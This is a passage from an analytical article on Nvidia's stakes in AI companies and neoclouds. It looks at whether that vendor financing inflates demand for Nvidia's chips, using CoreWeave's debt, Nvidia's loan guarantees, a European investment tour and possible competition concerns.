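| Neocloud without loans | $100 million | 90% | 70% | $63 million | $47.1 million |
| Neocloud that borrows $300 million | $400 million | 90% | 70% | $252 million | $188.5 million |
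| Software company | $100 million | 15% | 30% | $4.5 million | $3.4 million |

Only the neocloud with loans returns more to Nvidia than Nvidia invested. Nvidia would be $88.5 million ahead even if the neocloud's shares became worthless. The lenders supplied most of the money for the GPUs and would bear the largest loss if the neocloud failed, unless Nvidia had guaranteed their loans.

These sums also overstate what Nvidia gains by investing, because some of the sales would have happened anyway. If the AI developer would have bought $20 million of the same hardware with another investor's money, Nvidia's investment added only $10 million in sales, or about $7.5 million in gross profit. Investing in a company that other investors have refused could therefore add far more sales than investing in one that raises money easily.

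The 14 stakes from the October tour resemble the AI developer at best. If they made up the entire $2 billion and 30 per cent of it were spent on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would receive $600 million, about half a day's revenue at its latest rate. The $2 billion for the neocloud Nebius, combined with three borrowed dollars for each of Nvidia's, would bring Nvidia about $5 billion in sales. The charge of circular financing therefore fits Nebius much better than Doctolib, Avelios Medical or Reflex Aerospace.

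### Nvidia's holdings worldwide

Dina took the $99 billion of shares that Nvidia held by July 2026 as a sign that it "owns much of its own demand". Nvidia's November results allow a partial check on such figures because they show what the company actually paid. Osmonbekov reports that it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times the $4.95 billion it spent in the same period a year earlier. The $30 billion for OpenAI makes up just over half of that total. If the $40 billion that Nvidia committed in the first four months of 2026 includes OpenAI, the remaining $28.1 billion of spending would easily cover the other $10 billion.

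Nvidia's holdings rose by $92 billion in the year to July. Its purchases in the two nine-month periods came to $63 billion, and some of that spending fell outside the year. At least $29 billion of the rise must therefore have come from purchases in the winter quarter between those periods, or from higher prices for shares Nvidia already owned.

Nvidia's portfolio was worth more than $100 billion by November, and the company had made at least 293 deals since 2023, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026). At the end of September, more than $48 billion of the portfolio was in eight listed companies, mostly partners that buy Nvidia's products. These listed shares make the portfolio easier to value than one made up of startups, but they also mean that much of it could fall in price within days.

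The $2 billion promised in Paris equals only 3.4 per cent of what Nvidia spent on shares in the nine months. The full European total of $10 billion would be 17 per cent, or more than a third of the spending excluding OpenAI. That would be a surprisingly large fraction for Europe, given how much Nvidia has invested in American companies. The periods don't match exactly, but the comparison is another reason to suspect that the European total includes projects other than share purchases, or money not yet paid.

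Nvidia's results support Kisner's view that its cash flow was large enough for its purchases. The company made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the latest quarter, more than it had spent on shares in nine months.

Nvidia's guarantees are a bigger risk. Kress told analysts on 17 November that they had reached $118 billion, of which $105 billion supports PORTS-Pike, a data centre project in Ohio. Nvidia would have to pay the full $105 billion only if the project failed completely, but that guarantee is more than ten times what Huang said Nvidia had invested in all of Europe.

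It is very uncertain how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on its own money. The $58.1 billion would produce $17 billion in sales if it returned at the AI developer's rate, and $146 billion at the rate of the neocloud with loans. Nvidia's revenue in the last two quarters was $212 billion. The $146 billion figure is certainly too high, because OpenAI, which is not a neocloud, received more than half of the money. But the range shows why neither a central bank nor an investor can work out independent demand from Nvidia's published accounts.

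### CoreWeave and the neoclouds' debts

CoreWeave is the best-known neocloud that borrows heavily to buy GPUs. *NVIDIA, A Little Bit of Money In*, an analysis of company filings by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that Nvidia owns about 10 per cent of CoreWeave and also put $2 billion into it. CoreWeave's debt on 30 June was $35.6 billion, almost 18 times Nvidia's $2 billion. Cape Fear Advisors also found that a third neocloud, IREN, had included shares in the cost of its machines. This suggests that Nvidia can acquire a stake as part of a hardware deal without first paying cash.

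CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 25 per cent in the five trading days to 16 October, the week of Huang's first three stops, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026), which cited Reuters. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) described one of the deepest crises of confidence so far in an AI boom that relies increasingly on debt. The selling continued even after CoreWeave's chief executive pointed to its large backlog of signed contracts.

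CoreWeave's bonds show how lenders judged the risk. A bond pays fixed interest, so if its price falls, a new buyer gets a higher return, or yield. The bonds yielded 9.675 per cent when CoreWeave issued them in June and about 15 per cent by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). For a typical five-year bond, that rise would mean a price of about 82 cents per dollar borrowed.

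The higher yield makes new borrowing more expensive for CoreWeave, whether it borrows to repay old loans or to buy more GPUs. The interest on bonds it has already sold stays the same. Borrowing another $1 billion at 15 per cent would cost $150 million a year in interest, compared with $97 million at June's rate. A neocloud can afford that only if its customers pay enough for computing.

Phillips and Peck (2026) wrote in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that investors treated CoreWeave as an early warning sign for AI shares. That could exaggerate CoreWeave's importance, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon can pay for much of their hardware from profits. But even strong companies were borrowing much more. 樊 reports that companies had issued over $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

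The concern extended well beyond one company. *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reported that 87 per cent of respondents to the survey for the Federal Reserve's report named AI as an important risk to financial stability, up from 50 per cent in May. The Chinese news site's headline put future leases and guarantees for data centres at about $3 trillion. In November, Foroohar (2026) considered what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing collapsed in her Financial Times column, *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*.

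Nvidia's value had fallen to $3.7 trillion by 18 November, about 35 per cent below Dina's October figure. Huang had resigned six days earlier, so the fall can't be attributed to worries about circular financing alone. Nvidia's sales in the quarter were $115.8 billion, above the $109 billion analysts had forecast.

### The tour as a search for new customers

Basu saw the tour as a search for buyers while the neoclouds looked weak, and the Berlin keynote as a chance for Huang to calm investors by arguing that governments would pay for the next wave of AI. His view of the tour makes most sense for governments and established companies. The owners of Sferical One bought their GPUs with their own money, so that sale was evidence of independent demand, and more sales like it would be the best answer to the critics.

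European projects like Sferical One are small compared with Nvidia's existing sales. Nvidia's sales to neoclouds, industry, governments and other customers outside the largest cloud companies came to $47.5 billion in the latest quarter. Sferical One cost roughly $100 million in total, so Nvidia would need 475 such projects every quarter to match those sales. The EU's gigafactories could add much more, since three million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $90 billion, but the groups behind the three million figure had only expressed interest.

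The startup stakes have a different use, because the success of a company such as Agile Robots could lead others in its field to buy Nvidia's hardware with their own money. Those sales wouldn't be circular, even though Nvidia's investment helped create them. But they may take years, which is too late to help with the neoclouds' debts in 2026.

### Nvidia's reply

According to Uberti and colleagues, Kress said on the November call that Nvidia was proud of supporting the industry and would remain disciplined about future deals. She said that Nvidia looked closely at each company's strength and plans when helping customers to finance data centres, and that it took "a lot of work" to decide whether an investment was right. Careful selection reduces the chance that a customer will fail, but it doesn't show how much the customer would have bought without Nvidia's help.

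Nvidia had answered more directly in November 2025, when it told analysts in a memo that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue. That was easier to defend when it had spent less than $5 billion on shares in nine months. Its spending on shares has since risen almost twelvefold, and it now has the large guarantees as well.

Nvidia also argues that its customers are becoming more varied. In August, as Fortune (2026) reported, Kress said that buyers other than the largest cloud companies would make up roughly half of its data centre business. In the November figures, their share was 44 per cent, up from about 31 per cent a year before. This growth is only a partial answer to the charge of circular financing, because the group includes the neoclouds, and some of the growth may have come from customers that Nvidia funds.

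Nvidia also supports neoclouds by buying computing capacity from them. Kress put its future commitments to them at $32 billion. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Such a promise makes a neocloud's income more certain, which helps it borrow money to buy more GPUs. Nvidia needs a lot of computing for its own research, so it could use some of this capacity. But if it rented GPUs only because nobody else wanted them, it would be paying to use its own products.

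### Whether a company has to buy Nvidia's chips

It's unclear from Kress's reported remarks whether Nvidia requires the companies it invests in to buy its chips. No such condition appears in the coverage of the European stakes, but neither do the other terms.

Some of Nvidia's larger American deals did link its investments to use of its chips. Under a September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia was to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI began running Nvidia systems. When Nvidia and Microsoft announced investments in Anthropic that November, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia and OpenAI later replaced the staged plan with a single payment, so the original terms are a poor guide to what Nvidia asks of a small European startup.

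A contractual requirement to buy Nvidia chips may matter little to a company that already depends on Nvidia's software. Prima Mente trains its models on Nvidia GPUs and would probably keep doing so without one. A requirement would matter more to a neocloud, which could put AMD chips in some of its cabinets. It would also matter to Mistral, whose orders are large enough for a competitor to offer it a good price.

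A supplier's stakes in its customers can also concern competition authorities, even without a formal condition. A neocloud that Nvidia partly owns might receive scarce chips before an independent one does, and might hesitate to buy from Nvidia's competitors. In a June 2024 opinion on the generative AI sector, France's competition authority raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave and about AI developers' dependence on CUDA. The opinion did not find that Nvidia had broken the law.

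According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face. Regulators may examine the purchase of a whole company more closely than a minority stake. Many European developers download open-weight models from Hugging Face, so Nvidia would own an important distribution channel for free models.
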